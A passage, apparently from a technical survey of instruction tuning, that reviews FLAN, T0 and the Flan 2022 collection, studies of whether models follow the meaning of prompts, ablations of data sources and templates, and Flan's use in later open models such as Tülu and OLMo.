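|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Raw input | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The model trained with instructions had the highest average score, by at least 8 points. The model trained on raw input scored 18 points lower, but that gap overstates what instructions contribute, because this model had seen no instructions before the test. The model trained and tested with dataset names is a fairer comparison, and it still scored well below the instruction-trained model on reading comprehension, questions answered from memory, and translation.

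On entailment, dataset names worked about as well as full instructions. Names had the higher average (60.2 against 56.2), but the difference comes from CB, which has 56 examples. Without CB, both averages are about 54. A name such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" still states the task in words, though, so it is closer to a short instruction than to T5's label "cola".

FLAN's instruction tuning also helped when trained vectors replaced the written instructions in the prompt. In this method, called prompt tuning, researchers freeze the model's parameters and train only a few vectors that go in front of the input. Wei, Bosma and colleagues did this with 32 labelled examples per task. Accuracy on RTE was 52.4% with LaMDA-PT and 83.0% with FLAN, which had seen no entailment data during instruction tuning. FLAN must therefore have learned more than how to read instructions, perhaps skills that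 carry over between tasks or a habit of giving short, direct answers.

The number of templates per dataset mattered for T0 but not for FLAN. Sanh and colleagues trained versions of T0 with different numbers of templates, each for the same number of steps. They measured how much scores varied between prompt wordings by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores.

| Templates per dataset | Effect on the 11 held-out datasets |
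|---|---|
| 0 (untuned T5-LM) | Baseline |
| 1 | Much higher scores on some datasets, but no consistent change in spread |
| 5.7 on average (all that state the original task) | Compared with 1: median up on 8 datasets, spread down on 7 |
| 8.03 on average (turned-around templates as well) | Compared with 5.7: median up on 9 datasets, spread down on 8 |

A single template per dataset was enough for a large part of the gain, and extra wordings made the model better and usually steadier. Templates that reversed the task also helped, even though the tests never used them. Wei, Bosma and colleagues, by contrast, compared 1, 4 and 10 templates per dataset and found almost no effect. They had expected more templates to keep the model from overfitting to one wording, and suggest that a model of FLAN's size may not overfit so easily. Sanh and colleagues think the results differ because P3's templates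 vary more. Neither group tested the other's templates, so the reason for the difference remained unclear.

Increasing the number of T0's training datasets from 39 to 49 also raised the median score on all five datasets in this test, but it narrowed the spread of scores on only one. This was partly because a few prompt wordings kept scoring poorly while the others improved.

GPT-3's results show how fragile prompting could be without instruction tuning. Sanh and colleagues tested it on RTE with ten differently worded prompts. The prompt that OpenAI had published scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 52.96%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The interquartile range of those nine was only 1.28 points, but a small spread does not indicate robustness when the scores are all near chance.

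### Evidence that the wording may not matter

These results show that instruction-tuned models do better on unseen tasks, but not that the models use the meaning of the instructions. Sanh and colleagues took no position on why the prompts work. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether the meaning matters by giving models instructions that were deliberately wrong or irrelevant.

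They wrote more than 30 entailment templates in five categories. The premise comes before the text shown in the table, and the hypothesis comes after or inside that text.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that "…"? |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as: "…"? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. |
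| Null | No text at all |

If models use the meaning of their instructions, they should perform clearly better with instructive templates, but in most tests they did not. When T0 or T5-LM was trained on 4 to 256 labelled RTE examples, an irrelevant sentence worked as well as a proper question. GPT-3, with 16 examples in its prompt, did equally well with every template category except null. These results are harder to interpret, though, because the examples reveal the task regardless of the instruction.

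The zero-shot tests avoid that problem, but only the T0 models did well enough on them for a useful comparison. The table shows whether instructive templates scored significantly higher on RTE than each of the other categories.

| Model | Than moderately misleading | Than extremely misleading | Than irrelevant | Than null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion parameters | No | No | No | Yes |
| T0, 11 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
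| T0++, 11 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Larger models and those trained on more instruction data were more sensitive to the meaning of prompts. But even T0++ did suspiciously well with some bad prompts. On RTE, it scored 78% with a template for judging whether the premise was grammatical, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". Since every RTE sentence is grammatical, a model that followed the grammar instruction would have answered yes each time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% with a template containing an irrelevant remark about Middle English.

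Webson and Pavlick found that models responded to the meaning of words, but that the answer words mattered much more than the instruction. They trained models to answer with "yes" and "no", with arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", or with "yes" and "no" swapped. For ALBERT, a relative of BERT, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the score by 22.2 points after 32 training examples. Models often did better with a misleading question answered "yes" or "no" than with a proper question answered "cat" or "dog".

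Webson and Pavlick considered two other explanations for their results. A model might understand an instruction but lack the skill to carry it out, so they gave more weight to tests with some training examples. Or it might ignore the instruction altogether, but misleading and null templates did worse than the others, when they should have done equally well if that were true.

### Learning the format of the answer

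Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during tuning as well. They used Natural Instructions v2, which has 756 English training tasks and 119 test tasks, each with a written definition. Their main model was a T5-LM with 770 million parameters.

In one study, researchers reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of labels. For example, the definition of a task about choosing which of two sentences would make a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For writing tasks, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested with these stripped definitions scored almost the same as models with the full ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one that had a wrong answer in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples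 per task, and a slight difference with 200.

They then asked how well a program would do if it knew the permitted labels and picked one at random.

| Method | Answers in a valid format | Exact matches on classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5-LM | 27% | 12.8% |
| Tuned on 1 example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice among valid labels | 100% | 42.6% |
| Tuned on 200 examples per task | | 52% |

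With very little training data, the tuned model did no better than random guessing among the valid labels. Even with 200 examples per task, learning to guess among valid labels would account for about three-quarters of the gain.

Learning the output format cannot explain T0's original results in the same way, because Sanh and colleagues used rank classification for both T0 and the untuned T5-LM, so both always gave a valid answer. T0's lead must therefore come from choosing the correct answer more often. Kung and Peng's own results support this. On their test tasks, T0 gave a valid label only 65% of the time and matched the correct answer 34.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they used constrained decoding to force a valid label, T0's accuracy rose to 51.3%, almost 9 points above guessing.

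Their experiment with stripped definitions also has a weakness, because each prompt still contained two solved examples from which the model could work out the task. They repeated the test on a 3-billion-parameter T0 with T0's own prompts, keeping only the labels for classification tasks and no prompt text for writing tasks. Again they found little change (60.69 against 61.93). But most of T0's test questions come with a list of options, and a premise followed by a hypothesis and the labels "yes", "maybe" and "no" leaves little doubt about what to do.

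This may also explain why FLAN's own test had a different result. Removing the instructions from FLAN's training hurt performance most on translation and on answering questions from memory, where no labels indicate the task. Without an instruction, "The dog runs." could be a sentence to translate into French or German, a sentence to paraphrase, or the start of a story.

Kung and Peng found signs of a similar split in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on varied instructions written by an OpenAI model. When they stripped the definitions only at test time, Alpaca lost 3.4 points on classification tasks and 9.6 on writing tasks. Meta's LLaMA, the base model for Alpaca, lost only about 3 points on either type when it was both trained and tested with stripped definitions. A model can therefore learn to do without definitions, but Alpaca as released relied on them for open-ended answers.

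### What people do with bad instructions

The strongest reply to the 2021 study came from a team that included both researchers who wrote it. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the earlier paper had assumed, without checking, how people would respond to irrelevant and misleading prompts. They gave the same kinds of prompts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 504 of 597 responses, after removing people who had answered too fast.

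Each person's main result came from a single question, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier ones. For misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentence pairs where the instructed task and the entailment task had opposite answers. One prompt starts with the statement that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, then asks whether the next sentence, "A female rabbit is called a buck", has lots of similar words. The correct answer is yes for word overlap and no for entailment, so the response shows which task the person or model carried out.

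People ignored irrelevant text, as the models did. With the remark about Middle English, people scored 0.79 on entailment, T0++ and Flan-T5 both scored 0.83, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 0.67 and GPT-4 0.75. Guessing what the questioner probably wants is sensible when there is no usable instruction, and the 2021 paper was wrong to count it against the models.

The difference remained with misleading instructions. People mostly did what the instruction said, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment anyway. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0 on entailment because they answered the question asked. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, and T0++ scored 1, meaning it never followed the instruction. GPT-4 also scored 1 on this prompt, but it came closer to the human pattern over all the misleading prompts, though its results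 varied a lot.

Flan-T5 had been trained on entailment, so it may have been responding to a familiar type of sentence pair. T0++'s behaviour is harder to explain this way because it had not been trained on entailment. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that judging entailment may be an unusually natural task to perform on two sentences, and that results could differ for other tasks.

A small pilot study also weakens the argument based on the few-shot tests. Eight students each answered 32 entailment questions and learned after every answer whether it matched the entailment label. Those told to judge paraphrase soon noticed that the feedback did not fit their instruction and switched to judging entailment. A model that learns entailment from labelled examples despite a misleading instruction may be doing much the same.

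### Tests on newer models

Later tests have mostly used cases where following the instruction and doing the usual thing lead to different answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of instructions that run against the conventions of training data, based on the theory that tuning on conventional answers makes a model rigid. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) tested whether eight open models could pick out the instruction a user intended from other text phrased as instructions, and most of them struggled. Results depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request, and putting examples in the prompt was not enough to fix the problem.

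In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), instruction-tuned models lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions when only the style of the option labels changed. The paper traces this bias to the base models, which suggests that instruction tuning did not remove it. When the researchers removed the text of the options, so that the model only had to carry out the instruction, many models did worse than random choice.

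The clearest measurements by model size come from Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They gave five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, familiar tasks with an unusual request: pick a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or give twice the correct number. They also ran each question with a normal instruction. If $y$ is the correct answer, and $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ are the model's answers to the standard and non-standard instructions, their failure rate is

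$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y).$$

This rate measures how often the model still answered correctly after being told not to. It counts only questions the model can answer correctly, so a model cannot get a good score just by being bad at the task. The table shows percentages averaged over three wordings.

| Parameters | RACE-M (reading) | ARC-Challenge (science) | Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | MultiArith (arithmetic) |
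|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest models almost always ignored the request on reading and sentiment tasks, though they could do those tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model answered 81% of the reading questions correctly under normal instructions. The largest model nearly always complied on multiple-choice questions. So small models several years newer than T0++ and Flan-T5 still show the behaviour that Webson and colleagues saw in those models, but it is not a fixed limit of instruction tuning.

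Progress with size was uneven. On MultiArith, the 27-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 9-billion one, although it was better at the arithmetic. The two smallest models solved so few problems there that their rates are based on fewer than 20 each. Mid-sized models were also very sensitive to wording. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have followed some wordings and almost entirely ignored others.

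Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one family of models, and their set-up may exaggerate the failures. They switched off Qwen's thinking mode and took each multiple-choice answer from the scores for the first token. The model therefore had to work out the correct option and then avoid it without writing anything down, which is harder than if it could reason first.

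## What the Flan 2022 collection contains and what each ingredient adds

FLAN and T0 had different base models and templates, so their scores could not be used to judge which had better data. In 2022 Google combined both datasets with several others and tuned T5-LM and PaLM on them to produce Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) released the combined data as Flan 2022, along with a paper, *The Flan Collection*, that tests its parts on a single base model. Some later papers call the same data Flan v2.

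### The sources

| Source | What it contains | Share of the training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021, with new dialogue and program-synthesis data | The 62 datasets behind FLAN, plus conversations and programming problems | 46% |
| P3 | The T0 team's pool of prompted datasets | 28% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 1,556 tasks, each with a written definition | 25% |
| Reasoning data | Questions with written rationales | About 1% (the remainder) |

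Longpre and colleagues count 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples in the Flan 2022 collection. Super-Natural Instructions, the collection that Kung and Peng used, supplies about 85% of the tasks but a quarter of the mixture. Longpre and colleagues removed the MMLU tasks from Super-Natural Instructions so that MMLU could serve as a held-out test.

The sources word their instructions very differently. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which describes a similar project at Meta, illustrates this with COPA, the dataset about causes and effects. The table applies the same styles to an invented record and adds a few-shot version and an inverted one.

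| Form | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, Flan 2021 style | The boy dropped the glass. What is the effect? OPTIONS: The glass broke. / The glass filled with water. | The glass broke. |
| Zero-shot, P3 style | Exercise: pick the likelier alternative. The boy dropped the glass, so: The glass broke. / The glass filled with water. | The glass broke. |
| Zero-shot, Super-Natural Instructions style | A paragraph defining the task and the answer format, then: The boy dropped the glass. (1) The glass broke. (2) The glass filled with water. | 1 |
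| Few-shot | It began to rain. What is the effect? OPTIONS: She opened her umbrella. / She watered the garden. Answer: She opened her umbrella. Then the question about the glass. | The glass broke. |
| Inverted | Write a sentence that describes a likely cause of this event: The glass broke. | The boy dropped the glass. |

The few-shot prompts contain two, three or five solved examples. The instruction can come before or after the examples, the separators vary, and some multiple-choice prompts leave out the list of options. Longpre and colleagues say that this variety repeatedly improved their models during development, but they did not run a separate experiment on it.

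Inverted tasks use templates that swap what the model is given with what it must produce. Flan 2021, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions already included some of these tasks, so Longpre and colleagues wrote new templates for the remaining sources. In the dialogue data, the model gets the latest turn and writes the conversation that led up to it. In the programming data, it gets the code and writes the problem. A reasoning example has a question, an explanation and an answer, and the templates cover every way of giving the model some of these parts and asking for the rest. The team added three inverted examples for every ten regular ones.

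### Removing one ingredient at a time

Longpre and colleagues ran their tests on the 3-billion-parameter T5-LM, which was small enough for many training runs. They scored each tuned model on four sets of tests:

- eight held-in tasks, made up of four question-answering sets and four entailment sets
- five chain-of-thought (CoT) tasks, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, with prompts that ask for step-by-step explanations
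- MMLU, which was held out
- BBH, also held out, both with direct answers and with a chain of thought

Each cell in the table gives the zero-shot score and then the few-shot score.

| Training data | Held-in | CoT tasks | MMLU | BBH | BBH with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| No input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
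| No balancing of sources | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
| No few-shot templates | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 18.6 / 23.3 |

Held-out scores depend heavily on inversion and balancing, while held-in scores barely do, as one would expect of tasks the model trained on directly. Without balancing, MMLU falls by about 5 points zero-shot and 7 points few-shot, and BBH by 11 and 15. The results have no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

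### Mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts

Most earlier teams had written their training prompts for one setting, either zero-shot or few-shot. OpenAI had mixed the two for InstructGPT, an instruction-following model, but had not examined the choice. Longpre and colleagues expected a trade-off, especially in a small model, because training on one kind of prompt leaves less time for the other.

*The Flan Collection* varied the share of few-shot prompts in training from none to all and found no trade-off between zero-shot and few-shot performance on the held-in tasks or MMLU. Including only 5% few-shot prompts raised zero-shot scores sharply, and including 10% or more zero-shot prompts raised few-shot scores too. Results were best with between 10% and 90% few-shot prompts, and the exact proportion within that range hardly mattered. Longpre and Roberts (2023), in a blog post also titled *The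 Flan Collection*, concluded that mixing prompt types in training improves performance in every prompt setting at test time.

In the ablation, removing few-shot templates lowered every few-shot score, by between 5.5 and 13.7 points. Zero-shot scores fell by 1.3 points on held-in tasks, 3.0 on MMLU and 15.3 on BBH with a chain of thought, but rose from 35.8 to 38.9 on the CoT tasks and from 26.2 to 27.6 on BBH with direct answers. Few-shot templates therefore help reliably when the test prompt includes examples, but only on some tests when it does not.

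Without training on few-shot prompts, a model can score lower when the prompt includes solved examples. The model tuned without few-shot templates scored 47.3 on MMLU with no examples and 38.7 with them. The same base model tuned only on P3 fell from 46.1 to 34.1, and the version tuned only on Flan 2021 fell from 41.4 to 34.8. A 3-billion-parameter model apparently has to be trained on prompts with examples before it can benefit from them.

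### How much input inversion adds

Removing input inversion had the largest effect on zero-shot MMLU, lowering the score by 8.6 points, and it lowered the few-shot score by 11.2 points. The effect is surprisingly large given how little of the data seems to be involved.

Longpre and colleagues describe adding new inversions only to the dialogue, programming and reasoning data. If the ablation removed only those, it changed a small part of the mixture. Yet MMLU scores fell far more than when all the reasoning data was removed (2.8 and 5.5 points). In a separate test, leaving out all the dialogue data or all the programming data hardly affected MMLU scores. The ablation may also have removed inverted templates from the larger sources, or something else in the set-up may have changed, but Longpre and colleagues do not explain the larger drop.

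The evidence that inversion helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. Inverted templates had also helped T0. Longpre and colleagues had doubted that inversion would still help a collection with well over a thousand tasks, but their result suggests that it does.

### Which sources matter most

To set the weights, Longpre and colleagues gave all six sources equal weight and then left out one at a time. In the table, "rest of P3" means the part of P3 that is not in Flan 2021.

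| Training mixture | Held-in | CoT tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, equal weights | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Without Flan 2021 | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Without the rest of P3 | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Without Super-Natural Instructions | 65.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Without reasoning data | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Without program synthesis | 66.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| Without dialogue | 65.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
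| All sources, final weights | 66.4 | 40.1 | 48.1 |

Flan 2021 and the rest of P3 matter most for MMLU. Longpre and colleagues rank Super-Natural Instructions and the reasoning data next, and dialogue and program synthesis last. But removing any one of Super-Natural Instructions, the reasoning data or program synthesis gives the same MMLU score, 46.8, so MMLU alone does not rank these three. Removing Flan 2021 lowers the held-in score by 9.6 points, which is partly expected because held-in tests such as RTE and ANLI were among FLAN's datasets.

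The small effect of Super-Natural Instructions suggests that a collection's number of tasks is a poor measure of its value. It has far more tasks than the other sources put together, but leaving it out lowered the MMLU score by half a point and slightly improved the other two scores. According to Longpre and colleagues, the OPT-IML team also found that adding more of its tasks had limited benefit for held-out tasks, and linked this to the collection's unusual format.

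Longpre and colleagues used the table to narrow the range of possible weights and then relied on what they call "practitioner's intuition". The table could not give them the weights directly because it shows the effect of removing a source, but not whether doubling its share would help. Leaving out the rest of P3 also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points but raised the CoT score by 2.0, so any choice of weights favours some abilities over others. An exhaustive search over six weights would have taken a very large number of training runs, and methods for predicting good proportions, such as the one by Li and colleagues, came later.

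In this experiment, the final weights beat equal weights by only 0.8 points on MMLU and did worse on the CoT tasks. In the earlier ablation, balancing added about 5 to 7 points on MMLU. The two experiments must also differ in some other way, because the model without balancing scored at least 71.2 on held-in tasks in the earlier ablation, while the equally weighted model scored 64.9 in this experiment. Balancing seems to help on MMLU, but the size of the gain is uncertain from these results.

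### Comparison with other collections

Longpre and colleagues also tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5-LM on each older collection separately. The last two rows give the results Iyer and colleagues reported for their own models.

| Model | Held-in | CoT tasks | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-LM 3B + Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| T5-LM 3B + Flan 2021 | 68.4 / 56.3 | 24.6 / 22.7 | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |
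| T5-LM 3B + P3 | 70.5 / 62.8 | 25.6 / 25.6 | 46.1 / 34.1 | 26.0 / 30.8 |
| T5-LM 3B + Super-Natural Instructions | 50.3 / 42.2 | 13.8 / 14.3 | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 |
| OPT-IML 30B | – | – | 46.3 / 43.2 | – / 30.9 |
| OPT-IML 175B | – | – | 49.1 / 47.1 | – / 35.7 |

Flan 2022 beats the older collections in every column except zero-shot BBH, where Flan 2021 leads by 1.9 points. Its lead is largest with few-shot prompts. On MMLU, it leads the next-best collection by 4.2 points zero-shot and 17.6 few-shot.

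This lead reflects how the collection was built, including its templates, prompt types and mixture weights, as well as how much data it contains. Without mixture balancing, the full collection scores 45.4 on zero-shot MMLU, slightly below P3 alone, and without input inversion it scores 41.7.

The result for OPT-IML looks more dramatic, because a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scores higher than a model 58 times its size. Iyer and colleagues themselves say that their models fall short of Google's on MMLU and BBH. The two projects trained on much the same tasks. By Longpre and colleagues' estimate, 94% of OPT-IML's tasks also appear in Flan 2022 in some form. But several other things differ:

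| | Flan-T5 | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
| Pre-training | Span corruption on about 1 trillion tokens, then LM adaptation | Next-token prediction on 180 billion tokens |
| Weight on Flan 2021 | 46% (with dialogue and programs) | 20% |
| Weight on P3 | 28% | 45% |
| Weight on Super-Natural Instructions | 25% | 25% |
| Inverted templates | Kept, with more added | Removed from FLAN and P3 |

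Longpre and colleagues suspect that the templates and the mixture of prompt types account for most of the difference in instruction tuning. Their overview of earlier work lists input inversion among OPT-IML's methods, but Iyer and colleagues went through the FLAN and P3 templates by hand and deleted those that changed the original task, such as templates that turn question answering into question writing. If inversion matters as much as the ablation suggests, deleting these templates could partly explain OPT-IML's deficit.

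The base model probably matters a good deal too. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned several decoder-only models of about 7 billion parameters on the same instruction data. The tuned OPT scored 32.6 on MMLU, while Meta's newer LLaMA, pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 44.8. Tuning OPT on Flan 2022, or T5-LM on the OPT-IML data, would separate the effect of the base model from that of the tuning, but nobody seems to have done either.

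### Flan-T5 as a starting point for fine-tuning

Many users want a model for one task and have labelled examples of it. Longpre and colleagues tested whether these users should start from Flan-T5 or plain T5. They compared fine-tuning T5 on the task, using Flan-T5 without further training, and fine-tuning Flan-T5 on the task. They ran all fine-tuning for 100,000 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

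Fine-tuning Flan-T5 gave better results than fine-tuning T5 on held-in and held-out tasks. Flan-T5 without further training beat the fine-tuned T5 in some cases, mostly where labelled data were scarce. On the five held-out tasks, Flan-T5 also improved faster during fine-tuning and usually reached a higher peak. Instruction tuning takes a lot of compute, but it happens once, and anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards can train for less time.

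The held-in comparison is unsurprising because Flan-T5 had already trained on those tasks. The held-out tasks are a better test, but some of them resemble the training data. Two are entailment datasets, one made from clinical text, and Flan 2022 contains plenty of entailment data. The others cover biomedical questions, reading comprehension on passages with negation, and sentence similarity.

These results agree with ExT5's gains on tasks outside its mixture, but not with Raffel and colleagues' leave-one-out test, where multi-task training brought no gain. A larger and more varied set of tasks may explain the difference, though the instructions could also have contributed.

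### Flan data and chat data

Flan 2022 consists mostly of academic datasets with short answers. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers wanted models that could write long, helpful replies, so they began tuning on conversations instead. Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared twelve kinds of instruction data on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. These included a sample of 100,000 Flan examples and about 169,000 examples from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared online.

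| Tuning data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Questions in 11 languages | Coding | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Flan 2022 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Flan and three other human-written sets | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| The same four, plus three sets with GPT-written answers | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

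AlpacaEval tests replies to 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 compares each reply with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The model trained on Flan wins 3.2%, and the one trained on ShareGPT wins 70.5%. Their averages on the other five tests are close, at 35.1 for Flan and 36.3 for ShareGPT. The Flan model is much better at questions in other languages but much worse at coding, where training on Flan lowers the base model's score.

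Length explains much of the gap on AlpacaEval. Flan's target answers are less than a tenth as long as ShareGPT's on average (31 against 358), so a model tuned on Flan learns to reply briefly. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the replies. GPT-4, the judge, may favor longer text. In one case, it scored a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on the largest mixture above a 65-billion-parameter model tuned only on human-written data, but human raters found the larger model's replies acceptable more often.

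A very short reply is still a fault when someone asks for advice or a story. Chat data also reduced harmful output more than Flan data did. When prompted to produce toxic text about particular groups, the untuned model did so 82.6% of the time, the version tuned on Flan 61.4% and the version tuned on ShareGPT chats 2.5%.

The mixture of all seven sets, including Flan, had the best average score, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues used it to train a family of models called Tülu. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that a new mixture for the second version of Tülu improved the average by 13% for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1% for the 70-billion one, which suggests that the choice of instruction data matters less for larger models. The new mixture also lowered GSM8K scores, probably because it contained fewer chain-of-thought examples.

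### Flan in recent open models

Flan data were still in use in 2026, in a smaller role. *Tulu 3* (2024) uses 89,982 Flan prompts in its instruction-tuning stage, just under 10% of the 939,344 total. Another 12,141 appear in the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team chose Flan, a large compilation of traditional language tasks, for variety. The team measured the effect of removing the chat, safety, mathematics and synthetic "persona" data, but not the Flan data, so Flan's contribution to Tülu 3 is unknown.

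Other developers use Flan earlier, in mid-training, a short stage between pre-training and instruction tuning in which the model trains on a smaller set of higher-quality text. For OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the pool of mid-training data. The team used three samples from this pool. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Flan made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token sample, 16.7% of the 100-billion-token sample and 11.3% of the 300-billion-token sample. The largest sample contains every Flan example twice.

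The OLMo 2 team tested some early mixtures on a 7-billion-parameter model. The closest comparison is between a mixture of web, reference and mathematics data and a version that also had 6.7% Flan and 0.5% questions and answers from Stack Exchange forums.

| Mid-training data | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | GSM8K (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, reference and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
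| The same, with Flan and Stack Exchange | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The gains are under a point, and the loss on GSM8K is 11 questions. The total stayed at 50 billion tokens, so adding the instruction data left less room for everything else, including the mathematics. At this stage Flan seems to do little for benchmark scores. Mid-training as a whole had a much larger effect, raising the finished 7-billion-parameter model's average from 53.0 to 62.9.

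The next version, *Olmo 3*, cut Flan to 5% of a 100-billion-token mid-training mixture. The team kept Flan because it had improved question answering in small trial runs, which typically compared an even mix of candidate data and web text with web text alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, whose developers followed the OLMo 2 recipe and used Flan for 4.3% of their mid-training data. Researchers also use Flan as a standard example of instruction data, as in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which compares it with code, mathematics, general questions and web text. Most of these examples come from the Allen Institute or copy its methods, so they do not show how common Flan is elsewhere.

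Developers who reuse Flan have to remove benchmark examples first, because its templates are built around the same datasets that serve as benchmarks. The OLMo 2 team deleted any Flan document that shared 10% or more of its word sequences with a test example. The Olmo 3 team found that Flan was among its most contaminated sources and that its templates sometimes contained whole validation or test sets. The team removed more than 60,000 training examples of DROP, a reading test, from Flan and other sources. The model's DROP score then fell substantially, either because the model could no longer rely on memorized answers or because it had lost useful practice on that kind of question.

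## What training on written reasoning does to chain-of-thought performance

The reasoning data in Flan 2022 come from nine public datasets covering mathematics, science, everyday knowledge and entailment. Each question has a written rationale as well as an answer, and a developer can train a model with or without the rationale. The table shows both versions of an algebra problem from *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023), slightly shortened.

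| Form | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Solve 291c − 264c = 189 for c. | 7 |
| With a rationale | Solve 291c − 264c = 189 for c. Let's think step by step. | 291c − 264c = 189, so 27c = 189 and c = 7. The answer is 7. |

The second version needs no new loss function, because the rationale and the answer form a single target string. For an input $x$, a rationale $r$ and an answer $y$, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the loss as the negative log-probability of $r$ and $y$ together. It splits into two parts:

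$$-\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The first part trains the model to write the reasoning, and the second trains it to give the answer given that reasoning. Every token has equal weight, so long reasoning contributes more to the loss than a short answer. Suppose the reasoning has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.8, and the answer is one token with probability 0.9. The reasoning then contributes 4.46 to the loss and the answer 0.11.

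Because of teacher forcing, the model learns to answer from the correct rationale. At test time it must rely on the rationale it generates, so an error in an early step can carry through to the final answer.

### Removing the reasoning data from Flan 2022

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of the nine datasets by tuning the 3-billion-parameter T5-LM without them. Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

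| Training data | CoT tasks | BBH, direct answers | BBH with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Flan 2022 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| Without the reasoning data | 28.8 / 24.6 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| Flan 2021 only | 24.6 / 22.7 | 28.1 / 28.3 | 26.0 / 26.9 |

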